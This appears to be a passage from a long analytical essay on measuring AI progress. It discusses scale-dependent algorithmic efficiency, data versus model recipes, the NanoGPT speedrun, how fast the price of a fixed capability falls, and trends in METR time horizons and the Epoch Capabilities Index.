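When gains depend on scale, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which old method serves as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains one mixture-of-experts Transformer each year, using the same methods but more compute each time. Compared with an LSTM, its models become about 63% more efficient each year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. The models are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so the rate of progress is zero when that is the reference.

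The company has invented nothing after the first year, yet a researcher who compares its models with LSTMs would find steady exponential progress. A comparison with current methods can show no progress over the same period. No fact about the models determines which rate is right, because that depends on what the researcher wants to know. The LSTM comparison shows how much worse off the company would be without the Transformer. The comparison with current methods is more useful for forecasting next year's models.

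Mixture-of-experts models may also belong among the innovations that depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which their benefit grew with compute, reaching 7x at 10²² operations in one and 20x at 10²⁰ in the other. Gundlach and colleagues had counted it as a constant 2x. If the larger figures are right, even more of past progress required growing compute, and the efficiency gains over ordinary Transformers would also grow with scale.

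### Better data or better models

Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the training data, which may account for most of the gains. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public collection of training text and a model recipe, meaning the architecture, optimiser and training settings publicly known that year. They trained models on combinations from different years, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text or the reverse, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per model. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

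At the largest budget, better data gave a 12.0x gain over the six years and better recipes gave 3.7x. Together they make about 44x, or 1.9x a year, with data supplying about two thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Unlike the components in the car analogy, recipes and data improved the scores almost independently, since adding their effects explained 88% of the variation.

The early dataset, OpenWebText from 2019, was small and crude by later standards. It contains about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset, UltraFineWeb, drew on the whole web and used a trained classifier to select the text that most improves models.

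In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach disputes the view that most progress comes from improvements in data. His example is Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which matched the original's score on one benchmark with about a tenth of the training tokens. But OpenAI probably trained the original on a small dataset many times over, and a model learns less from repeated text than from new text. Much of the saving may therefore come from using more text once instead of less text repeatedly. Gundlach guesses that improving the text without increasing the amount was worth 2–4x.

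He also suspects that filtered text helps partly because it resembles the benchmark. The same may be true of Patel and Han's scores, because multiple-choice questions are similar to the educational material that filters tend to favour. Their 12.0x is a fair estimate of what a developer gained by switching to the newer dataset, but some of that gain comes from the quantity of data and some from its resemblance to the test.

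Patel and Han doubt that it carries over to large models. A small model can't hold much, so it benefits from carefully chosen text. A large one has spare capacity, and strict filtering leaves so little text that the developer must repeat it. They add that many improvements to the models were meant to keep training stable on thousands of chips or to fit larger models into memory, not to save operations. A measure of operations saved doesn't count the benefit of a method that makes a larger run possible.

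### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, tracks progress in finer detail. Entrants compete to train a 124-million-parameter model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Each record-breaking entry includes its code. METR (2026) reviewed all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026, during which 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

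METR used an AI coding tool to help grade each record by how original its idea was. Contributions rated shallow or moderate, such as switching to a newly released software library, supplied about 21x of the 31x total gain. Ideas taken directly from existing papers or software gave 6.7x, adapted ideas 3.0x and new inventions 1.6x, which multiply to roughly the total gain. Inventions became more common as contributors ran out of published ideas to copy. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

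The contest also shows how much a growth rate depends on its starting date. A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5x a year. But the first entry was close to a 2019 design, and the early records came mostly from catching up with five years of published research. Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over 2019 to 2026 and gets 1.6x a year. His figure better reflects the pace of research, and it is close to what he and his colleagues found in their own experiments at a similar scale.

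Official records list AI agents as contributors to four of the 77 improvements, each alongside a human. METR rated all four shallow to moderate, though one agent system, Station, found that the software had been ignoring one of its settings, a mistake people had missed for months. Four improvements are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, especially as recent improvements by people look much the same. METR doesn't know how closely people directed the agents, how much compute the agents used or how often they failed. In July, METR (2026) warned that reports of such contributions over-represent successes, which makes them a poor basis for estimating how much AI speeds up research.

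The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports a rough estimate of the human effort behind each improvement. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model make a separate estimate. Both came to about 16 hours of work for each 1% speedup, most of it spent on ideas that failed. By then the contest had reached 82 records and a 33-fold gain. If the same rate held throughout, the whole gain took about 5,600 hours, or roughly three years of one person's work. METR stresses that the 16-hour figure is very uncertain, but it relates improvement to effort, which hardly any other record of algorithmic progress allows.

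### Time or accumulated compute

Forecasters usually treat algorithmic efficiency as a function of time, as in the exponential-in-time model. It could also follow an experience curve, in which efficiency improves as cumulative training compute grows. This is plausible because researchers find better methods largely by training models and seeing what works.

Suppose that cumulative training compute grows 4x a year and efficiency 3x a year, roughly the older published rates. Cumulative compute then doubles twice a year. If efficiency improves with cumulative compute, each doubling multiplies the compute needed for a given performance by 1/√3, or 0.58, which is a learning rate of 42%. The experience-curve exponent b is ln 3 ÷ ln 4, or about 0.79.

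If the growth of cumulative compute slows to 2x a year, efficiency grows 1.7x a year (2 to the power 0.79) on the experience curve, but still 3x a year in the exponential-in-time model.

| Case | Cumulative compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Product, per year | Product after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 4x | 3x | 12x | about 250,000x |
| Slowdown, efficiency follows time | 2x | 3x | 6x | about 7,800x |
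| Slowdown, efficiency follows cumulative compute | 2x | 1.7x | 3.5x | about 500x |

The two models give identical results for the past, but their predictions differ by a factor of about 16 after five years. The difference would take a while to appear, because if growth in the compute used each year slowed from 4x to 2x, the cumulative total would still grow about 2.5x in the first year.

Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest another possibility, that the measured gain depends on the size of the current training run rather than on accumulated experience. The Transformer already existed in 2017, and its advantage over an LSTM grew because developers gave it more compute, whether or not they learned anything from doing so. If yearly compute stopped growing, cumulative compute would still rise, so a model based on accumulated experience forecasts that efficiency would improve about 3.4-fold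 over five years in the example above. If gains depend only on the size of a run, efficiency would stop improving. The exponential-in-time model forecasts a 243-fold improvement over the same five years.

The historical data can't settle the matter, for the reasons Sahal and Nordhaus gave. Cumulative compute, the size of the largest runs, research staff and spending have all risen steadily together, and better methods may attract the money for more compute. Even without these problems, settling it would require distinguishing efficiency growth of 1.7x from growth of 3x, and estimates of that growth have error ranges like 1x to 50x.

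Two pieces of evidence suggest that efficiency gains don't depend entirely on the size of the training run. Ho observes that capabilities kept improving during a recent year when training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the most likely reason. The speedrun also shows gains of 1.6x a year, even though its models never get larger. But its contributors took many of their ideas from researchers with far more compute, so it doesn't reliably show what people would discover if compute stopped growing everywhere.

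Sudden changes in wartime orders let Lafond and colleagues separate the effect of production from that of time. A real slowdown in compute growth would be the closest equivalent for AI. If investors stopped paying for ever larger data centres, researchers could tell from efficiency growth over the next few years which model was closer, provided that developers disclosed enough to measure it.

### What small experiments cannot show

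All of these experiments are tiny by industrial standards. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final ones in three days on eight chips that were already old. Patel and Han's largest models used 10¹⁹ operations, a fifty-millionth of what xAI used for Grok 4. At larger scale, the effects may shrink or grow, and they can even reverse. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped at small budgets and hurt at large ones. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

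The speedrun has the same weakness. Its founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to work on bigger models. Others clearly do, such as Muon, an optimiser from the third record that has been used to train large models including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. When entrants tried the improvements on a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, the gains were only slightly smaller, though that is still a small model.

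Innovations that only work at scale are harder to study this way, because they would fail in a small experiment and researchers would discard them. Training a model to reason step by step is probably an example, since it rewards correct answers and a model that rarely finds them learns little. Epoch AI estimates that this training improved early reasoning models' scores on some science and mathematics benchmarks as much as using about ten times the pretraining compute would have. None of the experiments described here includes that gain. Testing it at full scale takes a frontier company's budget, and those companies rarely publish such results, though OpenAI has recently released a record of its pretraining loss.

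## The market price of a fixed level of AI capability

AI companies keep most of their training results private, but they publish what they charge per million tokens. Researchers combine these prices with models' scores on public benchmarks to track how quickly a given level of capability gets cheaper. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, wrote on his blog in February 2025 that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and called this far stronger than Moore's law. Published estimates of the yearly decline range from less than twofold to 900-fold, mostly because they measure different things.

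### The cheapest model that reaches a score

The usual method is to find the cheapest model at each date that reaches a chosen benchmark score, then fit an exponential curve to those prices. Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions on which GPT-4 scored 33%. The price of the cheapest model scoring at least 33% fell as follows:

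| Date | Cheapest model | Its score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

In Epoch AI's fitted curve, the price falls by a factor of 40 a year. Using only the first and last prices gives a factor of about 26, so the estimate depends on the fit. The decline was also uneven. The price dropped twelvefold in one week, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Haiku, and hardly moved in the last seven months of the data. Haiku barely reached the required score on a test where guessing gets 25% and chance can easily shift a score by three points. If it had scored one point lower, the price would have stayed at $6 until April.

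Epoch AI's table has 21 such series, with yearly falls from 9x to 900x and a median of about 50x. The 900x figure annualizes a fall of about 60-fold over seven months in the lowest price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond. No price in the table fell 900-fold. The length of the record explains much of the spread, as all six series that cover less than a year show yearly falls of roughly 180x or more, while 13 of the 15 longer ones show falls below 80x. Epoch AI doubts that the fastest falls will persist. The series also aren't independent, since Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, supplies the final price in nine of them.

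### From tokens to tasks

A price per token doesn't tell buyers what an answer will cost. Reasoning models write out long chains of working, so a model can be cheaper per token and still cost more per question. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore estimated what it cost to run each model through a whole benchmark, by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest price on offer at the time. They then fitted this equation to data from April 2024 to November 2025:

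log(price of a run) = a + b × logit(score) + c × date

The logit of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient c shows how fast the price changes for a constant score. The main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 5.3x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.4x to 11.5x. On AIME, which consists of competition mathematics problems, it fell 11.7x a year (5.3x to 25.9x). For SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software bugs, the researchers had only 13 data points, and the interval is too wide to rule out a price increase. They attribute the gap between their results and Epoch AI's to counting the extra tokens, studying a later period and including many more models.

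Gundlach and colleagues also split the fall in prices into parts. Anyone can download and host an open-weight model, so its hosts compete and can't charge much more than the chips cost. If open-weight prices fall more slowly than prices in general, shrinking profit margins among other sellers may explain the difference. They then removed a 30% yearly fall in the cost of hardware and attributed the rest to algorithmic progress.

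| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.2x | 2.5x |
| Hardware | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| Algorithmic progress (the remainder) | 3.2x | 3.3x |
| All three multiplied | 5.3x | 11.7x |

The remainder is about 3x on both benchmarks, which is encouraging, but it isn't very robust. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models instead of only the best-value ones, the remainder on GPQA Diamond fell to 0.85x, meaning no progress. They argue that many developers care more about speed or other abilities than about the trade-off between price and benchmark score. That's reasonable, but it means the 3x pace applies only to the best-value models. The competition factor is also uncertain, because companies with closed models may have had better methods.

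A newer Epoch AI study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman and Emberson, 2026), finds a faster fall over a longer period. It estimates that the cost of a fixed score on five benchmarks has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13x a year, based on the cheapest way to reach each score across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* gives rates of 39–43% a quarter for games and puzzles, or 7x to 9x a year, and 50–52% a quarter for mathematics, or 16x to 19x a year.

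That study found that the price of a capability falls more slowly as the capability ages. When a score has just set a record, the cost of matching it falls by about 66% a quarter, or 75x a year. Two years later, it falls by 32% a quarter, or less than 5x a year. This slowdown probably explains much of the disagreement between studies, because a short series usually starts with a score that was recently a record. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern, with falls of 31x a year for the highest band of GPQA scores and 1.7x for the lowest. Emberson and Roodman suggest that a new capability commands a scarcity premium until competitors catch up.

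### Records cost more to set

The best models have meanwhile become more expensive to run. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost of running the record-holding model through a benchmark rose between 3x and 18x a year, a rough range because each benchmark had only five to seven record-holders. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The cost of setting a record can rise even as the price of a fixed level of capability falls. If a given amount of computation gets ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much of it, setting the new record costs ten times more.

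Some benchmark progress therefore reflects higher spending per question. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of a run constant, the best-value models' scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast. Holding cost constant made much less difference on the other two benchmarks.

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argues that bills are rising mostly because models are doing longer tasks. It estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a human would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as models have improved. If so, AI labour isn't getting more expensive relative to human labour, even though each task costs more. Buyers still have to identify the failed attempts, which make up half of all attempts at that horizon.

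### A price index for the whole market

The studies so far follow the cheapest or the best models, which many customers don't use. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead builds a price index for the whole market for text and code, much as statisticians do for computers. It combines many benchmarks into one capability score per model, then estimates how list prices per token changed from month to month for a constant score.

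Between January 2025 and July 2026, this quality-adjusted price fell by about 40%, or a factor of 1.7, per year (95% interval 10% to 59%). The average price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the whole decline came from sellers offering better models at similar prices. An index that follows each model's own price, as official statistics usually do for software, would have recorded a fall of only 7% a year. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when cheap new models arrived, and the index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

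Zhu's result also depends on the scale used to measure quality. He found signs that some developers had trained on the test questions of six benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Removing the six hardly changed how the models ranked, but it reduced the estimated yearly fall in price to about 29–32%, and in two of his three versions the fall was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. A price index depends on how far apart models are in quality, which a ranking doesn't show.

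Averaging explains part of the gap between 1.7x and Roodman's 13x. For 56 models on the marketplace OpenRouter in 2025, the price fell about 7x when Zhu counted every model equally and about 21x when he weighted them by use, so customers moved quickly to better value. But even the lowest price per token among models above a fixed capability level fell only 37% to 57% a year in his data, depending on the level. Zhu also studied a later period and priced tokens instead of tasks, which could explain some of the remaining gap.

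Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but in November 2026 he withdrew the result he had published in August. His three versions of the index show a rise of 36% a year from April 2025, a rise of 120% from September 2025 and a fall of 38% from March 2026. All three are statistically consistent with no change. The main problem is that he had token counts only from the summer of 2026 and had to apply them to every earlier month. His per-task data also include only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman's cost frontier, so they don't contradict the 13x figure.

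### Whether the prices follow an experience curve

All of these studies treat price as a function of time. To fit an experience curve, researchers would also need a measure of cumulative production, and each candidate has problems:

- Completed tasks are the closest equivalent of Wright's aircraft, but there is no public count of them, and tasks vary enormously in size.
- Tokens are easy for companies to count, but outsiders mostly see the traffic of marketplaces such as OpenRouter. A token is also a poor unit of output, because newer models may use many more of them to answer the same question.
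- Chips have the best records. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists estimates of shipments by quarter, including a doubling in the computing power of the Google-designed chips that Broadcom shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026. But companies use chips for training as well as for serving customers.

Epoch AI also estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6x. If cumulative output has grown at one of these rates, the implied learning rate depends heavily on which price study one uses.

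| Price measure | Yearly fall | Learning rate if output grows 2.6x a year | Learning rate if output grows 4.6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman, fixed benchmark score | 13x | 84% | 69% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, run of GPQA Diamond | 5.3x | 70% | 53% |
| Zhu, token of constant quality | 1.7x | 31% | 21% |

These figures are illustrations, not fitted curves, and the periods don't match. Still, they range from the classic figure for aircraft to nearly twice the 44% for transistors, so someone could choose data that make AI look like an ordinary experience curve or like nothing seen before.

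Zhu's monthly figures offer better evidence about the mechanism. In the three months when his index fell most, the prices of models already on sale barely changed. Ford's workers needed fewer hours per armoured car as they built more of the same design. If AI companies similarly learned to serve a model more cheaply by serving it a lot, and passed on the savings, its price would gradually fall. They may be learning this way and keeping the savings as profit, which list prices wouldn't show. But the price falls customers see come almost entirely from new models replacing old ones. In that respect AI resembles memory chips, where experience with one generation usually didn't help much with the next.

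### The comparison with Moore's law

Altman's claim of a tenfold fall each year fairly summarizes the drop in the lowest price of reaching a fixed benchmark score, and Roodman's estimate is slightly higher. Altman's example is weaker, because he wrote that the price per token fell about 150-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, but by Epoch AI's prices it fell only fivefold. The 150-fold figure is close to the drop for GPT-4o mini, which cost 144 times less than GPT-4 but scored lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

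Prices that aren't tied to a fixed score fall much more slowly. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. Du calls both rates faster than Moore's law, but the mid-tier rate almost exactly matches the popular 18-month version of the law.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) claims that AI's price is falling six times faster than that of computing and four times faster than that of DNA sequencing. These multiples appear to be ratios of logarithmic growth rates, which would put computing's price decline at about 1.5x a year. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that Roodman and Bye's computing data end in 2001 and their AI data only begin in 2023, with earlier AI prices extrapolated. The comparison favors AI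 because it sets three years at the start of one technology against sixty years of another.

The comparison is also uneven because the price of computing is the cost of an operation, while the price of AI is the cost of passing a test. The cost of passing a test falls as chips improve, at roughly the pace of Moore's law, but also for several other reasons, such as software that needs fewer operations. A fairer comparison would use the cost of solving a fixed computing problem, which better software has also reduced.

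Some of those other things aren't technical. Investors at a16z, a venture capital firm, list thinner margins among the causes of the fall, because companies can host free models such as Meta's and undercut one another. Companies may also sell below cost to win customers. But both effects have limits. If sellers went from an 80% profit margin, charging five times their costs, to charging a fifth of their costs, prices would fall 25-fold. A fall of 13x a year compounds to about 2,200-fold in three years, so even this extreme case would leave a factor of 88, or 4.4x a year, to explain.

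The effect of training for particular benchmarks is harder to bound. A small model trained on similar questions can match a larger one's score without matching its general ability, and a price study will then count it as a cheaper way to reach the same level. Emberson and Roodman accept that this happens but don't think it can explain the whole fall in price.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one, is a real technical gain, but it depends on someone having trained the large model, and the small model's price needn't cover that cost. This helps explain why capabilities get cheap so soon after they appear. Prices would probably fall more slowly if companies stopped paying to train new frontier models that smaller ones can learn from.

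Xiao and colleagues proposed a "densing law" in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 that doesn't use prices, so margins and chip prices can't affect it. They estimate how many parameters a reference family of models would need to match a given model's benchmark scores, then divide by the number that model has. A model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 8 billion has a density of 2. They found that the highest density among open models doubles about every 3.5 months, or nearly 11x a year. Distillation and benchmark training can still affect this figure. It also leaves out the length of a model's reasoning, and a small model that writes ten times as much may be no cheaper to run.

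That leaves the technical part of the price fall between about 3x a year, the remainder in Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, and 11x. Even 3x would be about twice the yearly factor of Moore's law at its popular 18-month pace. But none of these studies shows that the price decline is accelerating. The cost of any one capability falls more slowly as time passes, and Zhu's index for the whole market was flat in the first half of 2026. According to METR, Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before during that period.

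## Capability trends on benchmarks and in real work

Prices show how quickly existing capabilities are getting cheaper, but not whether the best models are improving faster than they used to. For that, researchers need a measure that stays useful for years. Most benchmarks don't, because models soon go from failing nearly every question to answering nearly all of them correctly. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have lasted longer than most. Progress on both sped up around 2024, but there is much less evidence that it has kept accelerating since.

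### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on three sets of software and research tasks, including 66 new short ones. They gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they then fitted a logistic curve that relates its chance of success to the time people needed:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵝ)

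Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that a model's 80% horizon was typically about a fifth of its 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. A model with a one-hour horizon would then succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

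The 80% horizon comes from the same curve as the 50% horizon, not from a separate measurement. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) points out that a model that gets better at long tasks it usually fails can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the improvement flattens the whole curve.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, up from 170, and re-estimated the growth rates. Confidence intervals are in brackets where METR published them.

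| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Yearly growth on 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, using old scores for the earliest models | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

Growth is faster when the period starts later, as would be expected if growth had sped up. But the new tasks also made the trend steeper. They lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. The models were the same, so these changes came mostly from the tasks and from chance. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

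Estimates for short periods vary widely. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research calculated in August 2025 that the doubling time had been about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025. He concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress was somewhat, but not much, faster than before. Five months later, METR put the doubling time for 2024 and 2025 together at 89 days.

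In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its statistical model, lowering its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If horizons double every 89 days, a 20% reduction is about a month of progress, so the correction only slightly flattens the trend.

### How the ECI combines benchmarks

The ECI combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* A simple average would be misleading, because models take different tests and newer tests are harder. Epoch AI instead estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, from a formula of this kind:

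expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Each benchmark has its own difficulty and its own slope a, which measures how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both tests.

The formula doesn't determine the scale. The predicted scores would stay the same if every ability and every difficulty rose by ten points, or if they all doubled and the slopes halved. Epoch AI therefore fixes two points by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

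On any one benchmark, each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. If ability rises by the same number of points each year, those odds grow exponentially. That makes the ECI comparable to the logarithm of METR's horizon, where a straight line also means exponential growth.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, is the most careful public test of whether progress has sped up. It covers four measures:

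- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, including competition problems and the research-level FrontierMath
- an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, t is time and the other letters are numbers estimated from the data.

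| Curve | Formula | What happens to the rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt | It stays constant |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and other models | It changes once, possibly with a jump |
| Piecewise linear | one line, or two that meet at a break | It changes at most once, at a date chosen by the fit |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | It rises, but more and more slowly |
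| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | It rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | It rises, and p determines how quickly |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | It rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | It rises without limit as t approaches t₀ |

Like Nagy and colleagues, Epoch AI scored each curve by hindcasting, which tests a curve on data it wasn't fitted to. After each round, it added one more model to the fitted data. It had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after the last fitted model.

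More frequent releases can look like faster progress, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One version used only models that set a record, and another used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two assigned each day either the best score so far or a value on a straight line between one record and the next. Epoch AI also left out observations one at a time (or a tenth of the days at a time) to see whether a different curve would fit best.

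All four versions gave the same main results. The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had all sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023. Across the three, treating reasoning models separately from other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started with a jump, and their trend was then roughly two to three times as steep as that of other models. But on each measure alone, several steadily accelerating curves forecast nearly as well, so the test couldn't establish an exact growth rate.

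WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fit its data best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because developers haven't trained recent models for the test's setting, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in trend hard to detect.

The reasoning split had an advantage over the other curves because Epoch AI already knew, when it ran the test, that reasoning models had arrived in late 2024 and were important. A forecaster in mid-2024 would not have known where to put the break. The result is therefore better evidence about the shape of the past trend than about how well anyone could have predicted it.

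The name may also give reasoning too much credit. Epoch AI says that several changes came within a few months of one another, including more reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries problems and is rewarded for good results) and more computing power for each answer. Its scores suggest that some of the speedup came even earlier. Among models without reasoning, the highest score rose only from 126.2 to 127.6 between March 2023 and April 2024, a little over one point a year, and then to 137.6 by February 2025, a rate of about 11 points a year. GPT-4's 2023 score could be off by several points, so the contrast may be exaggerated. But Todd notes that Epoch AI had earlier dated the faster trend to early 2024, months before the first reasoning model came out.

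### One change of rate or continuing acceleration

If the growth rate rose once and has been constant since, progress is faster than it was but is no longer accelerating. A single increase suggests a one-time cause, such as a new training method. If AI were speeding up its own development, the rate should keep rising.

The two patterns are hard to tell apart at first. Suppose the ECI record stands at 150 in August 2025 and is rising by 14 points a year. The table compares what happens if that rate stays at 14, increases by 4 each year, or falls back to its old level of 6.

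| What happens to the rate | August 2026 | August 2027 | August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays at 14 points a year | 164 | 178 | 192 |
| It rises steadily | 166 | 186 | 210 |
| It falls to 6 in August 2026 | 164 | 170 | 176 |

Steady growth and continuing acceleration would lead to scores only two points apart after one year. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a record in August 2026 runs from about 161 to 170, so a single new model's score can't show which is happening. After two years the difference would be eight points, which would be hard to miss. On METR's scale, the doubling time would stay the same under steady growth and get shorter with every doubling under continuing acceleration.

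*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues for a temporary speedup from reinforcement learning. Developers used to use far less compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, so they could increase that compute very quickly for a while. Once reinforcement learning uses about as much compute as pretraining, its compute can grow only as fast as total training compute. Overall, this would bring the old trend forward by less than a year. On this account, reinforcement learning compute had almost caught up with pretraining compute by the time of Grok 4, in the summer of 2025.

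The ECI has not slowed down since then. In data that Epoch AI collected up to 1 September 2026, the record for reasoning models rose linearly by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The rate was 14.8 points a year from the first of these records to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. These two figures use only three models, but they suggest that the ECI has so far changed rate once and then grown steadily, without a slowdown or a strong acceleration.

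Progress at a single company can look different. Anthropic's best released model gained about 13 points a year between June 2024 and August 2025, and about 21 points a year from then until June 2026. Over those ten months, the company went from more than five points behind the record to holding it. Some of its acceleration was therefore catching up, as Naam also observes in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. But catching up can't explain gains beyond the record, and METR's assessment inside Anthropic includes stronger, unreleased models.

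Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, shows how much the choice of index matters. Todd reports that the model seemed to make six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of the ECI, but outside estimates of its score on Epoch AI's version put it on the existing trend. He guesses that Anthropic's version includes more programming and other work in which a model acts over many steps. He thinks the jump is more likely to be an outlier or the result of an unusually large training run than a lasting change.

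Todd proposed a test. If Mythos was as far ahead as Anthropic's index suggested, its 80% time horizon should be about six hours. According to Naam, METR's chart shows four hours. That is still a large gain, since Todd gives one hour for Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. But horizons this long have such wide margins of error that falling short of six hours doesn't prove much.

### The limit of METR's suite

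METR can no longer measure the newest models precisely with its January suite. To find a model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks on which the model fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the suite "nearly saturated". The early version of Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. At a doubling time of four months, the interval covers about eleven months of progress, so it is compatible with either a slowdown or a sharp acceleration.

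METR released new tests in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment. Models designed new evaluations for METR, but its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

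### Weaknesses of the two measures

Epoch AI warns that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning, and AI companies have deliberately trained for them. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up. The results from METR's judgment tasks are consistent with this, although a single round of tests cannot measure the rate of improvement.

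Automatic checking can't be the whole explanation, because WeirdML scores code automatically and progress there didn't accelerate. Between August and October 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out work with tools) succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to OpenAI data reported in TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Yet communication is hard to check automatically, while much of the infrastructure work is code. It may matter more whether a task resembles what developers trained the model to do.

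Todd defends these measures by arguing that programming matters most for whether AI can speed up its own development. That's a good reason to watch them, but a doubling in programming ability doesn't imply a doubling in medicine or law.

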